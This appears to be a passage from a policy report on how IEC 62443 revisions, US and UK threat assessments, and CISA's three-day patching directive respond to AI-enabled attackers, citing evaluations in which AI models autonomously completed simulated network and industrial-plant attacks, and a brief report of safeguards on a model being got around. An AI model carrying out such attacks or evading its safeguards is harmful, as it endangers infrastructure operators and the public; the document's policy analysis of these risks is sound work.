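1. The technical committee agrees to revise the part.
2. Experts write a working draft.
3. The national committees, which represent member countries, comment on a committee draft.
4. The national committees vote on a revised draft over 12 weeks. At least two-thirds of participating members who vote must approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative.
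5. If the text still needs technical changes, they vote on a final draft over six weeks, under the same thresholds.
6. IEC publishes the new edition.

ISA also has to approve the text as an American National Standard. The two IEC votes take 18 weeks in total, which is a small part of the time a revision takes. Most of the time goes to writing the text and settling disagreements among a large group of experts, many with other jobs.

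| Document | Dates | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Part 2-1, the operator's program | 2010 edition replaced in 2024 | 14 years |
| Part 3-3, system requirements | First edition August 2013, second in progress in May 2026 | Almost 13 years so far |
| Specification on the industrial internet of things | Published December 2025 | Lapses after 4 years |
| European amendments to parts 4-1 and 4-2 | Drafts March 2026, publication expected August 2027 | About 17 months |

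According to ISA, the new part 2-1 reorganized the requirements into program elements and added a maturity model that grades how well an operator carries them out. ISA99 co-chair Eric Cosman defended the flexible approach in Process Online's *ISA updates ISA/IEC 62443 cybersecurity standard* (2025), arguing that a fixed set of mandatory practices could be too expensive at one site and inadequate at another. By May 2026, the experts were already working on a third edition.

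Part 3-3 has gone longer without a revision. IEC published it as *Industrial communication networks* (2013), when few people expected software to supply an attacker's expertise. Two years later, instrumentation.co.za's *ISA99 committee advances cybersecurity standards* (2015) reported that ISA99 was discussing the fundamental concepts of the series at a meeting in Frankfurt. Neither interval began with particular evidence about attackers, but both suggest how long a correction to the levels could take on the ordinary revision cycle.

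#### A quicker kind of document

IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025) explains how to apply the IEC 62443 series to the industrial internet of things, meaning sensors and controllers that communicate over the internet or with cloud services. According to its introduction, experts wrote much of the series before such devices were common. The guidance is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that IEC can publish sooner than a full standard because it needs only one round of voting among the national committees.

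The specification adds guidance without changing the requirements, and lists gaps for later revisions to fill. IEC will withdraw it automatically after four years, in December 2029, which puts some pressure on the committee to move the useful parts into the main standards. A similar specification on AI-enabled attackers could give operators guidance on how to grade a criminal who uses a capable AI model. This looks like the fastest formal way to provide that guidance, although the technology would change considerably in four years.

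#### A deadline from Europe

The European amendments are moving faster because a law depends on them. The European Commission asked CENELEC for standards to support the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital components. The EU adopted the act in 2024, and most of the duties it places on manufacturers begin in December 2027. CENELEC opened a 12-week consultation on both drafts on March 13, 2026, and forecasts publication in August 2027, four months before those duties begin.

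The draft of part 4-2 adds a full method for evaluating products, with acceptance criteria for individual requirements. The draft of part 4-1, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), adds a risk management practice for manufacturers. As with FERC's order on data centers, an outside authority with a deadline got the committee to produce a text much sooner than it would have on its usual schedule.

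While the consultation was open, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and AISI reported the first completed run on Cooling Tower. Any national committee could have cited these results in its comments on the attacker definitions in the draft of part 4-2, but it is unknown whether any did.

### Laws and certificates that cite old editions

Standards and laws often cite a particular edition of a standard by its year. Under the usual rule, which CENELEC prints in its list of references, a dated citation refers only to that edition, so a new edition doesn't automatically replace the old one everywhere.

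CENELEC approved part 3-3 as a European standard in April 2019, nearly six years after IEC published it, according to CENELEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2019). The European edition carries the 2013 text, and the 2026 amendment to part 4-2 cites that edition. A manufacturer who follows the amendment in 2028 will therefore still be using system requirements from 2013, even if IEC has published a second edition of part 3-3 by then.

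Under EU law, an IEC standard must also become a European standard, and the Commission must then cite it in the EU's Official Journal, a process that Proell describes. Only then is a product that follows the standard presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Until the Commission cites a newer edition, following the old one is legally safer, even if the new one offers better protection.

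National standards can also lag, because the European drafts propose giving countries up to 36 months to withdraw conflicting ones. If publication comes in August 2027 and the members confirm that period, a conflicting national standard could remain in place until August 2030, more than four years after the draft.

Manufacturers have good reason to want this stability, because they may spend years designing a controller that then runs in a plant for twenty years, and they need to know the requirements before they start. Buyers benefit too, since a certificate is useful to them only if two products with the same level passed the same test. And if a law automatically adopted every new edition, a committee of experts, many of them employed by manufacturers, could change companies' legal duties without a vote by a legislature or a decision by a regulator.

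These arguments apply to product requirements much more than to an operator's target. A factory can't redesign its controllers after each AI evaluation, but it can review which level a zone needs and add a login gateway. It therefore makes sense to keep the catalog of requirements stable while operators change their targets. This stops working if a law or contract also fixes the target, for example by requiring SL 2 at every pump station, because an operator can then comply fully with a level chosen for a weaker attacker.

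Certification bodies can add requirements without waiting for a new edition of the standard. In August 2026, ISASecure, which certifies products against the series, launched a scheme for high-criticality components. Automation World's *ISASecure Launches HCSA Certification Scheme For High-Criticality Industrial Components* (2026) reports that the scheme helps manufacturers meet NSA requirements and get onto a list of products for national security systems. A certifier could similarly add requirements to address AI-enabled attackers, and buyers who wanted the extra protection could ask for the certificate.

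### Work on AI-enabled attackers in 2026

ISA and IEC have paid much more attention to AI used in factories than to AI used by attackers. In a presentation at NIST in May 2026, Belliardi listed 14 implications of machine learning and autonomous agents for industrial safety and security. One was AI-enabled attacks, described as a "new challenge", and most of the others concerned AI that manufacturers use themselves. Belliardi was giving personal views, not the technical committee's position.

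The committee's structure has a similar emphasis, with groups on AI in industrial automation, industrial agents, and AI in functional safety (preventing injuries from equipment failures). None of the IEC 62443 projects Belliardi listed has AI-enabled attackers in its title, although any of them could cover the subject. In August, ISA (2026) announced a partnership with the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, which could give the committee another source of evidence about how attackers are changing.

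Several of the relevant parts are open for revision at the same time, including 1-1 (the series' general overview), 2-1, 3-3 and 4-2, so the committee has an unusually good opportunity to change the attacker definitions consistently. If the second edition of part 3-3 keeps the present definitions and the third takes as long as the second has, the next chance to change them will come around 2040.

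## Government threat and risk assessments for infrastructure sectors

IEC 62443 lets operators decide which attackers to plan for and encourages them to use threat intelligence from governments, so their plans depend a good deal on what governments provide. In 2023 the US government ordered a yearly assessment of AI risk in every infrastructure sector, but it revoked the order before the second round was due. In Britain, AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a British regulator wrote to operators about AISI's tests of the model.

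### The American assessments of 2024

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required the nine federal agencies that lead on the country's 16 critical infrastructure sectors to assess the risks of AI in those sectors. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, leads on water. The agencies had to send their first assessments to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) within 90 days, and new ones every year after that.

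CISA, which is part of DHS, gave the agencies a template and a list of AI risks in late 2023. The list covered attacks that use AI, attacks on the AI systems that infrastructure relies on, and AI that fails because of poor design or operation. CISA officials later said they had focused on finding out how the sectors use AI. The agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses and consistently expected AI to improve attackers' existing methods.

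The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed all 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for elections. GAO checked whether each included six activities that federal guidance treats as basic (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

| Activity | Fully done, out of 17 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | Two were incomplete |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None |
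| Identify potential risks | 0 | Only one gave the likelihood of a risk |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None measured both likelihood and magnitude of harm |
| Identify protective measures | 16 | One did not do this |
| Match measures to risks | 0 | Ten did not do this at all |

These gaps would have made it hard to use a capability evaluation. Without a likelihood, an agency can't calculate expected harm and has no earlier figure to revise when it gets a new test result. The failure to match measures to risks is just as serious for standards, because a committee that learned of a growing risk from one of these assessments would still have had to work out which requirement to strengthen.

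The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and a lack of data, and CISA's template had not called for likelihood. The lack of data is a fair excuse for leaving out precise figures. SaferAI's modelers spent far more effort on a single ransomware scenario and still got a range whose high end was nearly 100 times its low end. But the agencies could have used rough categories, as NERC did in its registry of grid risks.

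CISA issued a better template in August 2024, asking agencies to match measures to particular uses of AI and to include percentages or rankings. GAO found that the template still didn't fully cover likelihood, and recommended that DHS fix this quickly and share the result with every lead agency. DHS agreed and promised more guidance by March 31, 2025, two months after the second round of assessments was due, so that round probably had the same gap.

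In April 2024, three months after receiving the first round of assessments, DHS published voluntary safety and security guidelines for operators that drew on CISA's analysis of those assessments. But GAO's review didn't identify which sectors had which gaps, because the assessments might contain sensitive information, so a standards committee couldn't tell from the review whether its own sector's assessment was any good.

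### What survived the revocation

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, days before the second assessments were due, ending the requirement for yearly AI assessments. A law enacted in 2021 still requires the lead agencies to assess risks to their sectors. An agency can include AI in that work but presumably doesn't have to assess it separately.

National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which President Biden issued in April 2024, could have provided another route. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), it made CISA's director the national coordinator for infrastructure security and required a national risk management plan within a year and every two years after that. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure* (2024) adds that intelligence agencies were to share information with infrastructure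 owners and operators. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues write that the memorandum also empowered lead agencies to define and enforce cybersecurity requirements for their sectors. An agency that judged that AI had strengthened attackers could then have tightened those requirements in response.

In March 2025 the White House issued Executive Order 14239, which required a review of infrastructure policies within 180 days. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience* lists NSM-22 among the policies under review. DHS told GAO that it had paused work on NSM-22 during the review. As of February 2026, officials expected the review to end with final guidance in June, after which agencies would need more time to plan and act on that guidance. DHS estimated that it would carry out GAO's recommendation by March 31, 2027, more than two years after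 GAO asked it to act quickly.

In March 2025 DHS also ended arrangements that had supported confidential discussions of infrastructure risks between agencies and companies since 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). An agency could still call a utility about a sensitive test result, but it had lost an established forum for discussing the result with a whole sector. DHS proposed a replacement in July 2026 (Geller, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*, 2026).

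Executive Order 14239 had also called for a national strategy within 90 days. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) appeared in June 2026, about a year late. It promises a National Risk Register and revised risk assessment requirements, but it doesn't mention NSM-22 or attackers who use AI. It discusses AI only as a technology for the country to build and use.

The strategy calls for measuring risk through "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". A completed run on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated plant, is a reason to treat an AI-run attack on a plant as realistic, but an official could still call such an attack speculative because nobody has carried one out. NERC's scoring of grid risks has the same weakness.

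As of early December 2026, the latest publicly known set of sector assessments of AI risk dates from January 2024, more than two years before a model first completed Cooling Tower. Federal agencies have since issued warnings about particular attacks, including the August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers, but these don't rank the risks across a sector.

CISA would probably coordinate any new round of assessments. It is rebuilding after staffing cuts and has begun a yearlong review of its capabilities, according to an October report (DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). Its new strategic plan mentions AI only briefly (Geller (2026), *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). In November, CISA also told its staff what senior officials need to know about major risks (DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA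 outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). This might get an alarming test result to decision-makers sooner, but it doesn't provide a document that water companies or standards committees can read.

### The NCSC's forecast to 2027

The NCSC published its first assessment of AI's effect on hacking, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, in January 2024, the same month that the American agencies submitted theirs. It covered the next two years. The NCSC published a second assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, on May 7, 2025.

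The NCSC's assessments include likelihoods, which nearly all the American ones lacked. British government analysts use a fixed set of terms, each tied to a range of probabilities. "Unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, for example, and "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%. These likelihoods describe general developments, so an operator still has to estimate the risk to a particular plant. But they are definite enough for a reader to compare with later evidence.

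In May 2025 the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely to be developed by 2027, and that skilled people would still need to take part. It thought AI would almost certainly shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation, which had already shrunk to days, and that this was highly likely to increase the threat to critical infrastructure, particularly poorly secured OT. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defense by 2027, so it expected a divide between systems that keep up with attackers and a large share that don't.

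A year later, AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed both of its cyber ranges, including the simulated plant, without human help. This doesn't refute the forecast, because the model started inside undefended networks. It therefore skipped part of an end-to-end attack, and few people would call such networks an advanced target. Even a full attack on an advanced target wouldn't refute the forecast, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often.

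The result weakens the NCSC's judgment that skilled attackers would have to stay involved, which was the reason for its forecast. By the summer of 2026, an engineer would have been unwise to rely on that judgment without checking newer evidence. The NCSC had warned that technical surprise was likely, and it published another assessment of AI and cyber threats in 2026.

It's unclear how much AISI's testing contributed to the 2025 forecast. The NCSC describes its sources as classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public material, and doesn't name AISI. But the two organizations do work together. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, published on March 30, 2026, introduces a post they wrote together about using AI for defense.

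### One result on its way to operators

AISI's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview is the easiest result to trace because ministers and a regulator responded publicly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI urged organizations to install updates regularly, control access, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs.

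UK ministers then wrote an open letter pointing business leaders to the NCSC's guidance and to a bill that would strengthen protections for critical services. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, which carries the accompanying announcement, reports AISI's finding that capabilities were doubling every 4 months, down from every 8.

The announcement didn't specify that AISI's estimate concerned the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, so a business leader could easily take "capabilities" to mean something much broader. Rounding the doubling time from 4.7 months to 4 also raises a year's growth from about 6-fold to 8-fold.

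The government told businesses to take the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against ordinary ones. This advice fits the evidence reasonably well, since the test ranges contain common weaknesses such as reused passwords. NCSC chief executive Richard Horne wrote that AI would increasingly expose organizations that had not taken appropriate steps, as The Record reported. For these businesses, AISI's result mainly made familiar advice more urgent. The NCSC also warned of a coming flood of security updates, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'*.

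The clearest link between a test and infrastructure operators is an April 21 letter from Ofcom, the communications regulator, to operators of essential services. The letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), cited AISI's evaluation and called the model "a clear escalation in capability". Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations require these operators to have regard to relevant guidance from their regulator. It isn't obvious that such a letter counts as guidance, but an operator who ignored it would have to explain why after an attack.

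#### The Cyber Assessment Framework

British regulators usually judge operators' security with the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework. It lists security outcomes, such as controlling who can access systems, and indicators that help assessors judge whether an organization has achieved them. A regulator can specify which outcomes the operators in its sector must meet. The framework rarely sets details such as patching deadlines, so the NCSC doesn't have to rewrite it each time attackers get faster.

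Version 4.0, published in August 2025, added an outcome on understanding threats. Operators should know attackers' capabilities and methods and use this knowledge in their decisions about risk. An operator whose threat analysis still assumed in late 2026 that every serious intruder needs years of training would have trouble showing that it met this outcome. A new test result can therefore change what an operator needs to do even if the framework's text stays the same.

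Only part of this route is documented.

| Link | Status | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's work reaches the NCSC | Documented | AISI describes the cooperation, and the two wrote the March post together |
| AISI's results shape the NCSC's threat assessments | Inferred | The 2025 assessment doesn't name AISI as a source |
| AISI's results shape government advice | Documented | The April announcement put AISI's doubling time beside the recommended steps |
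| A regulator passes AISI's results to operators | Documented for Ofcom | Black's letter of April 21 |
| Regulators use the results when they apply the framework | Inferred | The outcome on understanding threats would allow it |
| Operators change their defenses as a result | Inferred | No public example is known |

The inferred links are plausible because AISI and the NCSC are both part of the British government and write posts together, so the NCSC's analysts are unlikely to ignore AISI's tests. But nobody outside the government can tell how much weight those analysts gave a particular result, or whether an inspector has ever questioned an outdated view of attackers.

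### Information-sharing centers

Most operators have no reason to read AISI's reports, so someone has to tell them about the important ones. In the United States, this is largely the job of information sharing and analysis centers, which collect threat warnings and pass them to companies in their sector. The centers grew out of a 1998 presidential directive on infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service notes that a commission found them "still embryonic" two years later.

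WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing center, shows how quickly such centers can now work. On June 10, 2026, CISA issued BOD 26-04, its new patching rule for federal agencies. The next day, WaterISAC published *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape (BOD 26-04)* (2026), which summarized the rule and explained why water companies should care about it even though it doesn't bind them. In a comment, WaterISAC's analyst named two newly released models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and told readers to expect attackers to exploit new flaws ever sooner.

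The note named the models but gave no test results. A sentence on each of two AISI findings would have made it considerably more useful to a water engineer. AISI had found that early versions of Mythos 5 could attack a corporate network but did not finish the Cooling Tower range. The first result suggests improving the office network's defenses soon. The second gives only a little reassurance about the controllers, because an earlier model had already finished the same range.

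A center can publish this kind of note in a day because it doesn't need a vote or a comment period. For the same reason, nobody has to read it or act on it. The invented water company's one security engineer might agree with the note and still have no budget for a second login check.

### Whether an assessment matters without a rule

The engineer's problem suggests that an assessment changes nothing unless a rule refers to it, and the American assessments support this objection. The agencies produced 17 of them, and DHS turned the findings into voluntary guidelines. No binding requirement is known to have changed as a result, and no operator lost an obligation when the order was revoked.

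A government threat assessment can affect how operators and standards bodies review risks, even if no rule mentions it by name. Operators have to review their own risks, and they need information about attackers to do it. Australian operators review risks in their risk management programs, and operators using IEC 62443 review them for each zone. Standards bodies also read government material. NERC, for example, used CISA's public advisories when it ranked risks to the grid.

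This reply seems right as long as someone checks whether the reviews are up to date. A British regulator can ask an operator what it knows about attackers and mark it down for a poor answer. American water companies face a looser requirement. Federal law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computer systems, and to certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done so, but only every five years. An American company the size of the invented one last had to certify by December 31, 2025, about three months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and would not have to certify again until the end of 2030.

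## The June 2026 executive order and the three-day patching rule

The federal government tightened a security rule for its own computers about nine weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2, and on June 10 CISA told federal agencies to fix their most dangerous software flaws within three days. CISA gave attackers' use of AI as one of its reasons, and it had probably started work on the rule before the president signed the order. The rule doesn't bind private utilities, and an American water company can go five years between certified risk assessments.

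### Project Glasswing and the reaction in Washington

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because attackers might use it to find and exploit unknown flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access so they could repair widely used software first. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* describes the first month's results. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier version of Claude had found. The internet services company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

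These results matter more for patching rules than a cyber range score does, because the flaws were real and in software that people use every day. Everyone who runs that software has to install a patch for each fix, and attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. An AI model that speeds up this comparison leaves operators less time to install the patch.

Infrastructure operators heard about Mythos through notices such as WaterISAC's, nine days after the announcement, and Ofcom's April 21 letter to British operators. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) called Mythos the first model to trigger panic and reported that the White House was considering a much stronger response, an executive order. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cited one source as saying that, before Mythos came out, officials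 had already been working on a security framework for AI used by governments.

### What Executive Order 14409 requires

The Federal Register published the full order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 2, on defending computer systems, gave CISA 30 days to issue binding operational directives, which are compulsory instructions to federal agencies, and gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. It also directed CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools.

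Section 3 gave the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark that tests how well AI models can hack, and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA director designates each model after consulting CISA's director, the national cyber director and other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model qualifies and give the government early access to it.

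#### What a designation sets off

| Party | What the order provides after a designation |
|---|---|
| Developer | May give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
| Trusted partners | May get early access if the developer and the government select them |
| Infrastructure operators | May get CISA's help in using the model for defense, "where appropriate" |
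| Sector regulators and standards bodies | Nothing |

The order doesn't require anyone to revise a sector's security standard, or even to check whether it is still adequate. It doesn't mention FERC or the Environmental Protection Agency. It directs NSA to share its assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", which doesn't include utilities or standards committees.

Suppose the NSA director finds that a new model can break into the control systems of a typical substation. The developer might hold the model back for a month, and a few large utilities might use it to search their own networks for weaknesses. CIP-007 would still let a utility take about 70 days to install a patch, and nobody would be required to review whether that was too long.

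Early access still helps, because a utility that closes its worst gaps before attackers get a similar model is better off than one that waits years for a new requirement. But the 30 days cover only the government's access, and the order sets no minimum head start for trusted partners. The order also sets no criteria for choosing them, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out, so a small water company can't tell whether it could qualify.

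#### The ban on reading the order as a licensing regime

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. White House adviser David Sacks and economic official Ryan Baasch had pushed for this language, a source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). Sacks also got the testing window cut to 30 days and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. The commentary *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and it still calls the framework mandatory in practice.

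The clause limits only what section 3 authorizes, so the government kept its other powers. It used one ten days later, on June 12, when the Commerce Department invoked export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This came three days after the public release, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026). Anthropic couldn't easily tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended access generally. News reports suggested that the government and a company using the models had found a way around some of the safeguards.

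Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because a developer that has just seen a competitor lose its product is hardly free to refuse a government request. The think tank is critical of the administration and concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but its point about the pressure on developers is persuasive.

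The important difference for infrastructure is that the government took a model off the market in days, while changing the requirements for a substation takes years. But restricting a model also takes it away from defenders. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that parts of NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute. The administration has since lifted the restrictions.

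### Binding Operational Directive 26-04

CISA issued its new patching rule eight days after the order. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) has agencies rank each flaw by four criteria:

- **Exposure:** whether the affected system is publicly exposed.
- **Known exploitation:** whether the flaw is in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that attackers have actually used.
- **Automation:** whether an attacker can automate every step needed to exploit the flaw.
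- **Impact:** whether the attacker gains total control of the system or only partial control.

For every flaw with an official identifier, CISA publishes whether it is being exploited, whether exploitation can be automated, and how severe the impact would be. The agency only has to determine whether its own system is exposed, but this is difficult for a large agency without a complete inventory of its systems.

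The more criteria a flaw meets, the sooner the agency must fix it. A flaw that meets all four has a three-day deadline, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, though a CISA official quoted by AFCEA, a defense technology association, said three criteria are enough. For these flaws, the agency must also carry out a "forensic triage", a check for signs that an attacker got in before the patch. This matters because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. A flaw that meets none of the criteria can wait until the next system upgrade, according to Tenable, which sells software for finding vulnerabilities.

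#### The rules it replaced and whom it binds

The directive combines and updates two earlier ones. BOD 19-02, from 2019, gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws and 30 days to fix high-severity flaws on systems connected to the internet. BOD 22-01 created the KEV catalog in 2021 and normally gave agencies two weeks to fix newly listed flaws. It required agencies to report progress but didn't penalize missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

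The 2019 rule set patching deadlines mainly by how severe a flaw was in general. Deadlines under the new rule also depend on where the affected system sits and what attackers can do with the flaw, so some severe flaws now get more time and others much less.

Only civilian agencies of the federal executive branch have to comply. The directive exempts national security systems and certain military and intelligence systems. It doesn't bind contractors directly, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that run or support their systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. In its announcement, CISA (2026) recommended the approach to any organization, but private utilities don't have to follow that advice.

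Agencies had 60 days to update their processes and 180 days, until December 7, 2026, to start meeting the deadlines. If Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on April 7 counts as the first evidence of the changed threat, the revision lag is eight months, compared with a probable six or seven years for CIP-003-11.

CISA could move this fast because the government was regulating itself. Federal law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue binding directives to civilian agencies. CISA did not need an industry ballot or FERC review, and no private company could object to the cost. A sector regulator with the same evidence would have faced all three.

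### One flaw in four situations

A hypothetical federal agency runs a dam. Its engineers log in from home through a gateway, and a researcher discloses a flaw in the gateway's software. An attacker can automate every step of the exploit and gain total control. The agency has one gateway on the internet and a second that only its internal network can reach. A separate flaw in an internal map-drawing program gives only partial control, and an attacker can't automate the exploit.

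| Situation | Exposed | Known exploited | Automatable | Total control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet gateway, before any known attack | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 days |
| Internet gateway, once attackers use the flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Internal gateway, before any known attack | No | No | Yes | Yes | Later than 3 days |
| Map program | No | No | No | No | Next upgrade |

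If CISA then lists the gateway flaw as exploited, the internal gateway also meets three criteria, and its deadline drops to three days. Before the first known attack, the agency running the gateways could get more time to test the patch by taking the internet gateway off the public internet, which would leave that gateway meeting only two criteria.

AI evaluations could affect the matrix through its automation criterion. If a test showed that an AI agent could adjust an exploit for each target alone, when this used to require a skilled person, CISA could change the answer on automation from no to yes. That would bring some deadlines forward without changing the directive. It's unclear whether CISA would count a result from a test range or wait until attackers had automated the exploit themselves.

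The exposure criterion fits AI-run attacks less well. AISI's ranges start with the attacker already inside the network, and models have moved from machine to machine in these tests. A flaw on an internal system meets one fewer criterion than the same flaw on an internet-facing system, so an agency may fix it later even though an AI agent inside the network could easily reach it. Giving internal flaws lower priority is sensible when staff are short, since most attackers must first get into the network, but it depends on the outer defenses keeping them out.

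### Whether AI evaluations caused the directive

CISA's stated reason in the directive is that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. Neither the directive's background discussion nor the executive order names an AI model or evaluation. CISA wrote more about flaws that attackers were already using, including in campaigns by foreign states against critical infrastructure.

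CISA officials Chris Butera and Jonathan Spring cited AI more directly in a blog post, writing that it was helping researchers and attackers find flaws and had vastly increased the pace of discovery. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* also reports that CISA linked the directive to AI's effect on the number of flaws and the time available to fix them. But the officials' figures on remediation came from Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, not from a test of a model.

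Work on the new deadlines seems to have begun before the order. Butera told reporters that CISA had discussed them with a few agencies and had analyzed the flaws at one large agency to see how many would fall into each group, which would be hard to do in eight days. In May, Tech Jack Solutions (2026) was already advising security teams in a readiness guide to prepare for tighter deadlines under the 2021 directive, though this is weak evidence of what CISA was planning. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, said the directive matched the approach his firm had taken with customers for years.

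Exploitation data probably shaped the content of the rule, and Mythos probably affected its timing. Three of the four criteria would make sense even if no AI model had ever found a flaw, and attackers could automate exploits long before 2026. CISA might well have shortened the deadlines without Mythos, but perhaps a year later and without a presidential order. The agency would have had little to issue within 30 days if the KEV catalog and the earlier directives had not existed.

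The case is weaker evidence for the influence of AI evaluations than the short timeline suggests. An alarming model led to a binding rule in nine weeks mainly because an agency with the legal authority to act already had most of the rule ready.

### Gold Eagle

Finding flaws faster helps only if someone fixes them. The order's clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate searches for flaws, confirm reported flaws, decide which to fix first, and help distribute patches. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14, 12 days after the order's deadline for forming it. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) lists CISA, the Treasury and the Defense Department among its members, along with infrastructure providers and open-source organizations that the White House didn't name.

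Coordination matters more when many people use similar AI models. If ten teams scan the same open-source program, they may all find the same flaw and send the program's volunteer maintainers ten reports to read. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes a reporting tool that CISA and the Treasury launched in August, designed to spot duplicates and help check reports. If the tool works, maintainers will have more time to write patches.

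Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw. Hsiao (2026), in *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap*, reported that analysts doubted whether it could get flaws fixed, not whether it could find them. At launch, the administration hadn't specified which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would work with CISA's existing programs. Data protection matters because a database of unpatched flaws in power and water systems would be an obvious target for spies.

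*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts said the government's promises were overblown, but that Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first. That seems a fair expectation. As of early December, no known public figures showed how many flaws it had helped to fix, how long the fixes took, or how many infrastructure operators had joined.

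### Whether agencies and operators can patch this fast

Organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalog in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon figures that CISA officials cited. The median time to fully fix a flaw rose to 43 days, about 14 times the three-day deadline. These figures cover organizations in general, so federal agencies may do better.

As with the grid's patching rule, faster attackers make little difference to an organization this slow, but they matter more to one that meets the new deadline. An agency that patches in three days is never exposed if attackers start using a flaw five days after the patch comes out, but it is exposed for two days if they start after one.

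CISA says agencies can patch a few flaws faster by patching most of them more slowly. At the large agency it analyzed, just 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. One agency is a small sample, though, and the share of flaws due in three days could rise if AI makes more exploits automatable. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog at CISA and now works for the security company runZero, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies could meet them.

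Nozomi Networks' *How to Meet the OMB M-26-14 and CISA BOD 26-04 Cybersecurity Requirements* notes that agencies also had plans for keeping security logs due on November 18 and must meet the first level of a new logging standard by December 18. Nozomi sells OT monitoring tools, so it has an interest in stressing the difficulty, but the deadlines are close together.

#### The 2026 figures on exploited flaws

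The best argument for CISA's approach is that attackers exploit few flaws. By mid-November 2026, VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

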